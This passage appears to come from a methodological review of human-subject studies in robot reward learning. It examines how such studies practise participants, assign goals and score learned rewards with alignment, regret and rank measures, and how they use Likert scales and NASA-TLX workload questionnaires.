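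*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reports a small study that made the opposite choice. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a form of reward learning that treats the person and the robot as a team with a shared reward function, which only the person knows. The robot expects the person to choose actions that teach it something. For example, if the possible recipes are tomato soup and a sandwich without tomatoes, someone who wants soup should start with the tomatoes. In the comparison condition, the robot assumed that the person was doing the task without trying to teach the robot.

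Twelve people prepared recipes with both virtual robots, in counterbalanced order. The researchers told them which robot was a "student" that expected them to teach it and which was an "observer" that would learn by watching, so that they could adapt to each robot and have the best chance of success.

The student's advantage, averaged over all the tasks, was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The student did significantly better only when there were five possible recipes, and each participant played just one such round with each robot. Opinions were much more one-sided, with nine of the twelve participants finding the student easier to work with and ten preferring it.

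The labels make those opinions difficult to interpret. "Student" suggests a robot making an effort, and "observer" suggests one that only watches. Many participants also reported behaving much the same way with both robots. One said she always picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If that was typical, the labels changed little about how people taught but could still have influenced how they rated the robots. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary and plan a larger one.

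Whether to tell participants which method is running depends on whether the methods require different behaviour from them. There is little reason to tell them if the methods take identical input, as when two algorithms learn from the same comparisons. But if a method works only when people know how it interprets their behaviour, hiding that information tests the method under conditions it was not designed for. A compromise is to explain how to use each method but give the methods neutral names, such as "robot 1" and "robot 2".

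Some comparisons cannot be blinded. Participants in the mug study knew whether they had heard an explanation. The experimenter, who read the messages aloud, also knew and could have influenced participants through tone or encouragement. A recorded voice would reduce that risk. The reward scores are less vulnerable to this influence than the preferences, because a program calculated the scores from the arm's movements, but a participant who tries harder in one condition can still affect both.

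### What practice does

Participants start with a familiarisation phase because a first attempt with a robot mostly reflects how well someone copes with unfamiliar equipment. They have to learn how stiff the arm is, which button starts the recording and how much to move before the robot registers it. If they learned this during the measured tasks, the scores would be noisier, and those in the first condition would be hurt most. Practice also lets researchers catch misunderstandings before they affect the data.

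Practice can be extensive. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), people taught a robot individual features instead of a whole task. To teach distance from a laptop, for instance, a person starts with the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance is comfortable. This movement is called a feature trace, and the method assumes that the feature's value falls steadily along it.

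Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the twelve participants took part online, dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. They watched an instruction video and read a manual. They then saw a three-dimensional picture of a practice feature, horizontal distance from a person, and gave ten traces to teach it to the robot. Finally, the researchers showed participants their traces and what the robot had learned from those traces, so that they could learn from their mistakes.

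The measured part began only after this. Participants taught the robot three features, using ten traces for each: height above the table, distance from a laptop, and distance from a person, with the space in front of the person counting more than the space to the side. They saw what the robot had learned only after finishing all three.

The features the robot learned from participants were far more accurate than randomly initialised ones. Their errors were not significantly larger than those of features learned from the researchers' own traces (p = 0.096), but with twelve people this isn't evidence that the two were equally good. Frustrated participants mostly blamed the mouse interface.

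The study shows that people with a technical background, which all twelve participants had, can teach simple features after a fair amount of coaching. It does not show how they would do on a first attempt. The practice feature was also very similar to two of the three measured ones. Distance from a person and distance from a laptop both use a horizontal radius of 0.3 metres, so a participant who had learned to move the arm outwards in several directions could do the same again. Height above the table was the only measured feature that required a clearly different movement.

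Jin and colleagues gave participants one practice round per game and used early failures as an outcome measure. They counted how many of the five rounds each participant lost before starting to succeed consistently. In the arm game, this averaged 0.82 rounds with the older method and zero with the new one. In the drone game, the averages were 0.24 and zero, which was not a significant difference. With several practice rounds, most of these failures would probably have happened before the recording started, and the methods would have looked more alike.

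The right amount of practice depends on the claim being tested. Long practice suits a claim about how well a method works for regular users, such as warehouse workers who get a day of training. If the claim is that newcomers can teach a robot without help, participants should get little or no practice. Researchers can learn about both if they record the practice phase and report it separately, which takes almost no extra work because the participants are already there.

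### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

Practice can also change what people's answers mean. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a system learns from people's judgements of its behaviour. They tried to get people to choose the way the algorithm assumes, instead of designing an algorithm to fit the way people choose.

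Their experiments used a game instead of a robot. Participants compared short routes of a delivery vehicle on a grid, where each move usually loses a point, collecting a coin earns a point and reaching the destination earns 50. The researchers taught everyone these rules so that they could check each participant's answers against a known reward function.

The researchers considered two main rules for how people choose between routes. Under the first, which most algorithms assume, people prefer the route with the higher score so far. Under the second, people prefer the route with the least regret, which is the score lost compared with the best possible play. The rules can favour different routes. For example, a three-move route that collects two coins while driving away from the destination scores −1, while a route that drives straight towards the destination without finding a coin scores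 −3. The first rule favours the route with the coins, but the second favours the direct route if driving straight there is the best available plan.

The researchers tried three ways to influence people, each tested between subjects against a control group. First, they displayed each route's score or regret next to it. Second, they trained people in one of the rules. Participants learned to calculate the relevant quantity, worked through an example and judged 18 practice pairs, and on 12 of these they were told whether they were right. Third, and most mildly, the researchers changed the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

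| Intervention | People per group | Moved answers towards score so far? | Moved answers towards lowest regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Different question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Slightly, but not significantly |

Fatigue may explain the failure in the new game. People trained on regret found it harder to focus than people trained on the score and were less confident that they could work out the quantity. The control group's answers were also fairly close to the regret rule already, which left less room for improvement.

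The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In another version of the game, tunnels moved the vehicle to a random place. To encourage answers that followed a third rule, based on how much a route had changed the expected final score, the researchers asked ten people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The answers moved significantly towards the regret rule but not towards the intended one.

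Two problems weaken the evidence. First, the significance tests treat each answer as a separate observation. A training group supplied almost 500 answers, but they came from only ten people, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the p-values are probably too small. Second, the researchers excluded many participants who failed checks of attention and understanding: 19 of 49 in the main training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment. The exclusions in the training experiment were uneven, with 9 of 19 people removed from the control group, 9 of 19 from the group trained on the score, and only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret. This can make the groups less comparable, even if people were assigned to them at random.

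Third, the training experiment also changed the question. The people trained on the score had to say which path had the highest score so far, while the control group said which path they preferred, so the effect of the training can't be separated from the effect of asking for a calculation. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the people trained on the score rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, against 6.3 for those trained on regret. Some of them were evidently following instructions more than expressing a preference.

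Closer agreement with the assumed rule did not always lead to a better reward function. Training participants on regret helped the algorithm learn rewards that produced near-optimal driving more often. Training them on the score made their answers fit the algorithm's assumption better, but the learned rewards did comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the score rule, which can leave several reward functions consistent with the same answers.

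These experiments matter for robot studies because ordinary practice sessions often include milder versions of the same interventions. Instructions to focus on one feature and feedback on practice attempts both show people which rule to use. If the participants then behave much like the simulated users, the instructions may be partly responsible. That is acceptable if future users will get the same training, but any estimate of how much effort the method saves should then include the effort of training. In the delivery game, people who skipped the training finished in about half the time.

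## How can a learned reward be scored when the participant's true reward is unknown?

A volunteer, unlike a simulated user, has no known reward weights. Someone may know that the robot should stay away from the laptop, but few people could say how many extra centimetres of travel that is worth. Researchers therefore either assign participants a preference and choose the weights themselves, or use a score that doesn't require weights.

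| Score | What it compares | What researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Weight similarity | Learned weights and true weights | The true weights |
| Relative reward or regret | The robot's chosen behaviour and the best available one | The true reward function and a planner |
| Prediction of held-out choices | Predicted answers and actual answers | Answers that the method did not learn from |
| Rank agreement | Two orderings of the same behaviours | A person's ranking of varied behaviours |
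| Participant's own rating | The result and the participant's opinion of it | A result that the participant can inspect |
| Built-in reward | The robot's behaviour and the task designer's objective | A simulated task that comes with a reward function |

### Similar weights, different behaviour

The usual measure of weight similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which papers in the field call alignment:

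alignment = (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖)

Here w is the true weight vector, w′ is the estimate, and the bars stand for a vector's length. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The measure ignores length, which makes sense because doubling every weight doesn't change which behaviour is best. Some researchers use the mean squared difference between the weights instead.

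The alternative is to ask how well the robot would do if it acted on the estimate. A planner finds the best path under the estimated weights, T′, and the best path under the true weights, T. Researchers then use the true weights to score both:

relative reward = R(T′, w) / R(T, w)

regret = R(T, w) − R(T′, w)

A perfect estimate has a relative reward of 1 and a regret of 0. If the rewards are negative, researchers invert the ratio so that 1 is still the best score. Many methods keep a range of possible weights instead of a single estimate. Researchers can then average the regret over that range, giving likelier weights more influence. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), which reports a study with 101 online participants, uses this average and adds up how much it falls during each participant's rounds of teaching.

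Wilde and Alonso-Mora show that weight similarity and relative reward can disagree, even in a very simple problem. Their robot drives at constant speed along Dubins paths, which are made of straight lines and circular arcs, and it can choose how tightly to turn. The reward penalizes path length and total squared jerk (a measure of how abruptly the motion changes). The user gives each feature a weight of 0.5. Estimate A gives length 0.4 and jerk 0.6, and estimate B reverses these weights.

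| Estimate | Alignment | Relative reward, first goal | Regret, first goal | Relative reward, second goal | Regret, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 1 | 0 |

Alignment doesn't distinguish the two estimates, and neither does the mean squared difference, which is 0.01 for both. But on the way to the first goal, B loses more than six times as much reward as A. When the researchers move the goal, B produces the user's ideal path exactly and A does worse, so a team that tested only the first goal would have picked the worse estimate for the second.

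A planner turns the reward weights into behaviour, and its output can change abruptly. For example, many different weights may take a robot along the same tight path around one side of an obstacle, until at some point a slightly higher weight on path length sends it around the other side. A fairly large error in the weights may therefore do no harm, while a small one may lead to a much worse path.

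Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove two worst-case theorems. First, if alignment is even slightly below 1, there is no limit to how much reward the robot can lose. Second, a relative reward close to 1 in the training environment can fall to 0 in some test environments. The theorems don't establish how often such failures occur.

The researchers simulated three tasks: driving along Dubins paths near people, driving a car on a road, and serving drinks with a robot arm. They drew 100 random weight vectors instead of running a learning algorithm, then picked some of the vectors as true users and treated all 100 as possible estimates. They repeated this until they had 1,000 user-environment pairs.

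| Task | Features | Mean correlation of alignment with relative reward | Lowest and highest | Mean correlation of relative reward in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins paths | 3 | 0.41 | −0.30 to 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Car | 4 | 0.45 | −0.39 to 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Serving drinks | 8 | 0.45 | −0.06 to 0.87 | 0.80 |

A correlation of 0.45 means one measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. The ranges are arguably more worrying than the averages, because for some users and environments better-aligned estimates tended to earn less reward. Random vectors are also spread more widely than the estimates a working method would return. The correlations may well be weaker among good estimates, since narrowing a variable's range usually weakens its correlations.

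Testing in several environments, as Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest, deals with part of the problem. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues compute a normalised reward from a large test set of paths with many start and end positions. They take the 20 paths that the learned reward ranks highest, average their ground-truth rewards, and divide by the range of rewards in the set. But those 20 paths can come from whichever start and end positions make the task easiest. A robot at work has to find the best path between two particular points, so it may do worse than this score suggests.

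### Scoring against people's judgements

Researchers can set aside some of a participant's answers and check how many the learned reward predicts, which does not require knowing the true weights. The log-likelihood of those answers also accounts for how confident each prediction was. Wilde and Alonso-Mora consider both measures suitable for user studies, but note that they are indirect and depend on which questions the researchers set aside.

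How accurately a learned reward predicts a participant's answers can depend heavily on the choice of questions. If one of two paths goes straight through a vase, almost any reward function will predict the answer. If the paths are nearly equally good, even the true reward function will often be wrong, because people choose inconsistently. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be close to the best possible or quite poor. Asking some questions twice would give a rough idea of how consistent each participant is, and so of the best accuracy a method could reach.

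The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a more developed version of this approach. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose having a person rank a set of behaviours and comparing that ranking with the one that the reward function implies. Despite its name, the coefficient doesn't compare weights. It is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

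coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only by the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only by the person. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

The paper illustrates this with a self-driving car. A reward function gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The four options (success, staying parked, the gamble and a crash) make six pairs. The reward function orders five of them as most people would and reverses one, so the coefficient is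 (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

Without ties, the coefficient equals twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus 1, so it is prediction accuracy on a different scale. Muslimani and colleagues mainly add an account of when such a score can be trusted. They prove that it stays the same when someone multiplies the reward by a positive number, and also under potential-based shaping, a common way to speed up training by giving the robot a bonus for reaching promising positions and taking it back when the robot leaves them. The second result requires the behaviours in each pair to share the same starting conditions. Earlier measures either required a ground-truth reward or could only show whether a reward function was aligned, not how closely.

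The researchers also advise ranking varied behaviours, because a set from one part of the task can miss errors elsewhere. In a small grid game about finding food and water, scores from 12 behaviours correlated highly with scores from 1,200. A participant could rank 12 clips in one session, but a robot arm with many features may need a larger set. They warn that the score can mislead if the stated ranking doesn't reflect what the person believes.

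Another weakness is that the coefficient weights every pair equally. In the car example, the reward function still ranks the successful trip first, so a car choosing freely among the four options would drive safely. If the reward function had swapped the top two options instead, the coefficient would still be 0.67, but the car would choose the wrong one. Muslimani and colleagues count lower-ranked behaviour because a robot that learns by trial and error goes through a lot of mediocre behaviour, and its reward function has to guide it there too. Regret is a more relevant measure for a robot that plans its best path directly.

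Some evidence suggests that better rank agreement leads to better behaviour. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 experienced practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. The target preferences came from one of the researchers, who had judged 148 pairs of clips. Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time if not. With six people in one group and five in the other, the difference was only just significant (one-sided p = 0.042).

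Other researchers have since used the coefficient to compare a learned reward with a known one. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses 500 trajectories, far more than a volunteer could rank. The larger number makes the score more precise, but relying on a known reward gives up the coefficient's main advantage for user studies, that it needs only a person's judgements.

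Researchers who evaluate general-purpose reward models for robots also lack a known reward. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, say that a common substitute is to check whether a model's scores rise during an expert's video. They object that this check often misses the details of how a robot does the task. Instead, they treat people's comparisons of two recorded attempts as the ground truth.

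### The reward that comes with the task

Standard simulated tasks come with a reward function written by their designers. Kharyal and colleagues used this built-in reward to score rewards learned from eight people's ratings. They trained a new agent on each learned reward and measured how much built-in reward the agent earned. This method is convenient because it requires nothing more from the participants and lets researchers plot results from people and simulated users on the same chart.

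But the score is a fair measure only if participants want what the task's designer wanted. Kharyal and colleagues encouraged this by describing good behaviour in advance. For a simulated arm that reaches for a target, they told people to favour slow, controlled movements and to give the highest ratings to clips in which the arm stayed near the target throughout. Even so, people often gave different ratings to clips with similar built-in rewards. The researchers see this as a sign that human feedback can capture preferences that the built-in reward leaves out. If so, learning those preferences would not raise the method's score and may even lower it.

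Cao and colleagues found a more direct conflict. In comparisons like one they illustrate, most of their volunteers preferred the clip with the lower built-in reward, even though the screen showed both totals. They attribute this to motions that can score well but still look clumsy or indirect. A method that learned these volunteers' preferences perfectly would therefore lose points on the built-in reward.

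### Giving participants a goal

An assigned goal gives researchers a ground-truth reward, provided they can translate the instruction into weights. Tung and colleagues did this for both tasks in their user study:

| Task | Instruction to participants | Weights used for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying coffee across a table | Avoid passing over electronics | Electronics −2.0, path length −1.0, fruit −0.1, accessories −0.1 |
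| Delivering food through streets | Avoid asphalt; the robot can cross grass, but this may be less energy efficient | Asphalt −5.0, grass −2.0, path length −1.0, paved ground −0.1, concrete −0.1 |

The table instruction doesn't specify how long a detour the robot should take to avoid electronics, but the scoring weights do. Suppose path A has one point above the laptop and a length of 5, while path B avoids all the objects and has a length of 8. Under the scoring weights, A is better, with a reward of −2 − 5 = −7 against −8 for B. A participant who follows the instruction and picks B is therefore scored as wrong.

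Tung and colleagues score the learned weights rather than each answer, but an answer implying that one point above electronics is worse than three extra units of length still distorts the result, because the scoring weights equate that point with two units. The street task has the same problem. With length included, the penalty is 6 for a unit of asphalt and 3 for a unit of grass, so someone who would cross three units of grass to avoid one of asphalt is following the instruction but contradicting the weights.

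The size of the penalty depends on the score. Tung and colleagues calculate the rewards that the learned and assigned weights give to a grid of feature values, and report the correlation between the two sets of rewards. If the grid contains every combination of values, this correlation equals the alignment calculated after multiplying each weight by how much its feature varies. It therefore shares alignment's weakness of not showing which path the robot would choose.

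If all the features vary equally and a participant cares only about electronics, a method that learned this preference perfectly would score 2.0 / √(2.0² + 1.0² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.89. A method that wrongly assumed some concern for path length could score higher. Tung and colleagues suggest that a few unusually low scores in the table task may come from participants who didn't follow the instructions, but some of these scores may come from participants who followed them too literally.

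Merker and colleagues assigned a goal more thoroughly in *Asking Smarter Questions*. They told participants all four objectives of the coffee task and showed them three paths chosen under the ground-truth reward. Examples can convey trade-offs that a list of objectives can't, such as how much height the arm should give up to stay clear of the laptop. Three paths still leave many trade-offs unspecified. When the robot asked for attention to one feature, one participant was unsure how much to prioritise it over the others.

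Assigning participants a goal, even a clear one, changes what the study measures. Participants must remember a rule and apply it to each question, so the score partly reflects how well they relay an instruction. This may be easier than expressing their own preference, because anyone can check whether a line crosses a laptop, or harder, because they can't rely on their own reaction to the motion. Since everyone has the same goal, the study also can't show whether the method adapts to different people. For example, a method that happened to start out biased toward avoiding electronics would look good with every participant.

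There is still a good case for assigned goals. They let researchers score people and simulated users in the same way, and they remove differences in what participants are trying to teach. When each participant uses every method, any mismatch between the instruction and the weights affects all the methods, though not necessarily equally. Participants may not have settled preferences anyway. Someone who has never shared a kitchen with a robot may not know how far it should detour to avoid a pair of headphones. And in some jobs, the task is to pass on someone else's instructions, as when a warehouse worker teaches a robot the company's safety rules.

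Researchers can reduce the mismatch by explaining the trade-offs and testing whether participants understand them. They can also rescore the results with several weight vectors that all fit the instruction. If a different method wins under some of these vectors, the original result depended on exact weights that participants were never told.

### Letting people keep their own preferences

Some teams don't assign participants a goal. Dennler and colleagues chose to study a robot's signals partly because people have varied tastes in them and don't need to be told what to prefer. They trained a reward model on 70% of each person's ranking data and tested its predictions on the other 30%. Ten rankings of five behaviours contain 100 pairs, so the test covers about 30 pairs per person, and a single pair changes that person's accuracy by more than three percentage points. In a study like this, it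 is safer to hold out whole rankings than individual pairs, because if someone prefers A to B and B to C in the training data, a preference for A over C already follows from those two pairs.

The same researchers also wanted an alignment score, which requires true weights, so they substituted the features of each person's favourite signal. This is a reasonable guess if the favourite has a lot of whatever the person likes, but a favourite chosen from a few dozen signals may be far from the person's ideal. The substitute also isn't fully independent of the estimate being scored. The alignment score uses up to 100 pairs, which is all that ten rankings provide, so the estimate appears to draw on the same rankings that identified the favourite.

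Another option is to ask people for their ideal choices. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) describes an online study in which 60 people judged a robot's plans for feeding them five meals. The robot had to decide, among other things, which dip to use, how the person would signal that they were ready, and whether to speak. After each meal, participants compared sets of choices on a five-point scale and reported their own ideal dip, signal and amount of speech. The learning method's choices matched these reports better as the meals went on, and from the second meal participants significantly preferred them. Asking works well for choices that people can name, but it would not work for a parameter such as the weight on squared jerk.

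Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, relied on participants' own ratings. Twelve people taught a robot how the situation should change its behaviour, for example how much further it should stay from a person when it carries a sharper utensil. For each participant, the researchers trained one model on the first 25 answers, one on the first 50 and one on all 100. Participants then inspected their three trained models and an untrained one, all unlabelled, and rated and ranked how well each captured their preference. All three trained models did significantly better than the untrained one, and the model trained on 50 answers did better than the one trained on 25, but ratings levelled off beyond 50.

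With simulated users, the same paper measures how often the learned reward picks the better of two situations and compares the new method with several others. The human participants rated only versions of the new method. Their ratings show that it learned something they recognised as their own preference, but not that it learned more than the other methods would have.

The study also shows that assigning participants a goal can hide how much their own preferences differ. Six of the twelve participants shared the same general preference about distance from a person, while the other six described five different variations. Seven agreed about distance from a hot stove, and the other five each wanted something different.

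## What do questionnaires about workload and preference measure?

Most user studies in reward learning score what the robot learned and also ask participants what it was like to teach it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, for instance, Merker and colleagues asked whether the comparisons were easy to answer, whether people understood their purpose, and whether people felt able to express what the robot needed to learn. For such questions, researchers mostly use Likert items, the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, and a forced choice between methods.

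A Likert item is a statement that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Tung and colleagues used the seven-point item "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me". Many surveys mix such statements with questions that have other endpoints. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) compares choosing between motions with telling the robot how to improve one. Its survey includes the question "How did the robot's learning capabilities affect your interaction experience?", with answers from 1 (negatively) to 5 (positively).

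The NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, has six questions, each answered with a rating. Two of them are "How mentally demanding was the task?" and "How hurried or rushed was the pace of the task?" The others cover physical demand, effort, frustration and how successful the person felt.

Participants usually make a forced choice between methods at the end of the session. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), they answer "Overall, which method do you prefer?" and then explain their choice.

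Ratings and forced choices can give different impressions of the same study. In the simulated bed bath by Madan and colleagues, seven of the eight participants preferred the new control method for this kind of care. But on a five-point scale, the new method averaged 4.82 for comfort, against 4.65 for the other method, and 4.65 for safety, against 4.59. The gap was larger for task performance, at 3.06 against 2.53, so people may have chosen the new method mainly because it was better at wiping off the ground coffee that served as dirt. A forced choice shows how many people prefer a method, but not how strongly. Ratings can show the strength of a preference, unless both methods score so close to the top of the scale that there is little room for a difference.

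### One item or several

When a questionnaire measures something with a single item, a person who misreads it or ticks a box at random adds an error that nothing else in the data can offset. Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Four Years in Review*, recommend combining at least four items when the subject is complex, such as trust in a robot. Errors then tend to average out, and the items can cover more than one aspect of the subject. Strictly, a Likert scale is this set of related items, not the row of numbers under each one. A single item can be enough for something simple and concrete such as, arguably, how easy it was to choose between two paths.

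Dennler and colleagues used two scales from earlier research, each with four items rated from 0 to 8. One measured ease of use, with items such as "I find the robot easy to teach". The other measured whether people thought the robot had adapted to them, with items such as "The robot's behavior has changed over time because of my interaction with it".

Before averaging the items, researchers should check whether people answer them in a similar way. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

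α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. Alpha is 0 if the answers to different items are unrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the item variances. Alpha is 1 if each person gives the same answer to every item. Researchers usually treat 0.7 as acceptable.

Smith and colleagues report alphas for four scales, each with three seven-point items. The table also shows the average correlation between items that each alpha implies if the items have equal variance. Their method, BlenDAgger, mixes the person's commands with the robot's own during a correction, while the older method gives the person full control. The Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses explain the ratings, one that the methods differ and the other that they don't. Smith and colleagues treat values above 3 as evidence of a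 difference, values below a third as evidence against one, and anything in between as inconclusive.

| Scale | Alpha | Implied average correlation | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| I knew when the robot needed to be corrected | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| I was willing to intervene | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| The robot helped me provide corrections | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Perceived smoothness | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

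The third scale has a low alpha. People who agreed with one of its items often didn't agree with the others, so the average has no clear meaning. Perhaps shared control helped in one respect and got in the way in another, or perhaps people understood the items differently. Smith and colleagues advise caution with this result, and it would be a mistake to conclude from it that people did not find the robot helpful. The researchers could look at the three items separately for clues, but a new study would need better questions. The low alpha is no reason to distrust the other three scales.

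With 14 participants, alpha is a rough estimate. It also rises with the number of items, so eight items with an average correlation of only 0.24 would have an alpha of about 0.71 and pass the usual test. Schrum and colleagues add that a high alpha doesn't prove that the items measure just one thing. They recommend factor analysis, which looks for groups of related items, but this generally needs far more people than a small robot study has.

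A very high alpha can also mean that the items are redundant. In the study by Dennler and colleagues, alpha was 0.89 for the ease-of-use scale and 0.97 for the adaptation scale. All four adaptation items describe the robot as changing or improving "over time because of my interaction with it", so answering them is close to answering one question four times. This repetition reduces error from careless answers, but the four items cover little more than one would.

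Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using an established scale, although popular ones vary in how well their developers documented them. The HRI Scale Database's *Scales by Category* scores each scale out of 100, based on how many of 13 development and testing steps a paper gave relevant information about. The Robotic Social Attributes Scale scores 85 (11 steps), while the Godspeed scale, another questionnaire about impressions of robots, scores only 23 (3 steps). Because the scores reflect only whether a paper gave this information, a high score does not guarantee that the scale suits a particular study.

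### How often researchers make mistakes

Schrum and colleagues reviewed 110 papers with Likert-type questions from the 2016 to 2019 meetings of the main conference on human-robot interaction. Only three combined a properly designed scale with proper statistical testing.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Called a single item a Likert scale | 29% |
| Called a rating between two opposites, such as sad and happy, a Likert scale | 7% |
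| Had a questionable scale design, such as too few items or no reported alpha | 37% |
| Reported the mean and standard deviation of single items | 31% |
| Used parametric tests on single items without checking for skew or stating assumptions | 21% |
| Did not confirm the assumptions of a parametric test | 56% |
| Tested several items for one hypothesis without correcting for the number of tests | 11% |

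Parametric tests, such as the t-test, depend on assumptions about how the data are distributed. They also treat the steps between adjacent answers as equal, but the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may not be the same size as the step from "neutral" to "agree". Rank-based tests, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, depend less on these assumptions.

Some of these errors are more serious than others. Calling an item a scale may mislead readers without changing the result, and statisticians disagree about whether parametric tests on single items do much harm. Schrum and colleagues admit that their own earlier work did not follow best practice, and they point out that their count does not refute any paper's conclusions. The figure of three in 110 is therefore better evidence of careless methods than of false findings.

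The choice of test matters more when samples are small. Schrum et al. cite a comparison in which the t-test produced more false positives than the rank-based Wilcoxon test with samples of 5 to 15. Tung et al. and Dennler et al. used rank-based tests. Madan et al. used t-tests on single five-point items from 11 people, in a study of two ways to tell a robot that it was pressing too hard. Two of their three results had p-values below 0.001 and would probably remain significant under a different test. The third had a p-value below 0.05 and is more doubtful.

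### Different versions of the workload questionnaire

A NASA-TLX total depends on how researchers combine the ratings of six factors. In the original version, people also compare the factors in 15 pairs and choose which one in each pair contributed more to their workload. The number of times a person chooses a factor becomes its weight. Many teams skip this step and take a simple average of the ratings.

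Suppose someone rates mental demand at 70 out of 100, physical demand at 10 and the other four at 30. The simple average is about 33. If the person always picked mental demand in the comparisons and never picked physical demand, the weighted total is (5 × 70 + 0 × 10 + 10 × 30) / 15, or about 43. The same ratings can give totals that differ by ten points, so comparing totals across studies is risky.

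Other teams change the questions in the questionnaire. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrating a task by guiding the robot's arm by hand, using a joystick, and steering with hand gestures.

| Study | Participants | Version | Main workload result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 14 | Weighted total | Inconclusive |
| Shankar and colleagues | 10 | Separate ratings | Free-form feedback scored lower than comparisons on every rating |
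| Vanc and colleagues | 8 | Five ratings from 1 to 7, without time pressure | Hand guiding had the lowest mental demand, effort and frustration |
| Madan and colleagues | 11 | Three ratings from 1 to 5 | Descriptions scored lower than numbers on all three |

Leaving out questions shortens the session but can hide a difference between the methods. Vanc and colleagues did not ask about time pressure, even though wrapping a cable took about 24 seconds by hand, 65 with the joystick and 75 with gestures. The averages they reported are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of the eight participants completed the questionnaire.

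In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a person secretly does part of the robot's job, Madan and colleagues measured the burden of giving feedback, keeping only the questionnaire items on mental demand, hurriedness and irritation. Participants reported discomfort either in words, such as feeling slightly uncomfortable around the abdomen, or as a change in force in newtons. Ten of the 11 preferred words, which also scored significantly better on all three ratings. This isn't surprising, because few people know what two newtons feel like. Numbers are more precise, though, and the ratings don't measure how much accuracy the robot would lose by relying on words. Words might also have had less of an advantage over a third option, such as buttons for "a little less" and "much less".

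Workload ratings are most useful when the methods being compared require different work from people, unlike in the mug study by Merker and colleagues, where the physical task was always the same. But the ratings are hard to interpret when one condition takes much longer than the others. Shankar and colleagues asked their ten participants with paralysis to express their preferences through a questionnaire, by comparing pairs of robot settings, and in their own words, which a language model turned into rules for the robot. The questionnaire took a little over four minutes on average and the free-form feedback a little over six, while the comparisons continued until the 30-minute limit. Comparisons scored worse on every workload rating, but half an hour of almost any repetitive task would probably score worse than six minutes of talking. The team also used a comparison method that requires every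 possible pair. Methods that select only the most informative questions need fewer answers, so the result does not show that comparisons in general are this tiring.

On average, participants rated free-form feedback as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire and felt they had performed better with it, even though it took two minutes longer. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for free-form feedback, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one participant who was exhausted after doing the comparisons immediately beforehand. Without that person, both averages were lower for free-form feedback.

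Removing a participant after seeing the results is always open to question, but the explanation is plausible. The team varied the order of the methods with a Latin square. If they used a single square of three orders, free-form feedback came directly after the comparisons in two orders, while the questionnaire did so in none. Fatigue from the comparisons would then have affected free-form feedback more than the questionnaire, and a rest between methods would have been better than excluding the participant.

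### Politeness and novelty

Guessing which method is new can affect participants' ratings, partly because participants often want to help the researchers. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that reveal what a study is meant to find. To limit the influence of these cues, Shankar and colleagues varied the order of the methods and told participants that the robot in the videos followed pre-recorded logic. Telling them this may have reduced any feeling that the robot deserved encouragement, but they could probably still guess that the researchers hoped they would prefer speaking freely to comparing dozens of pairs.

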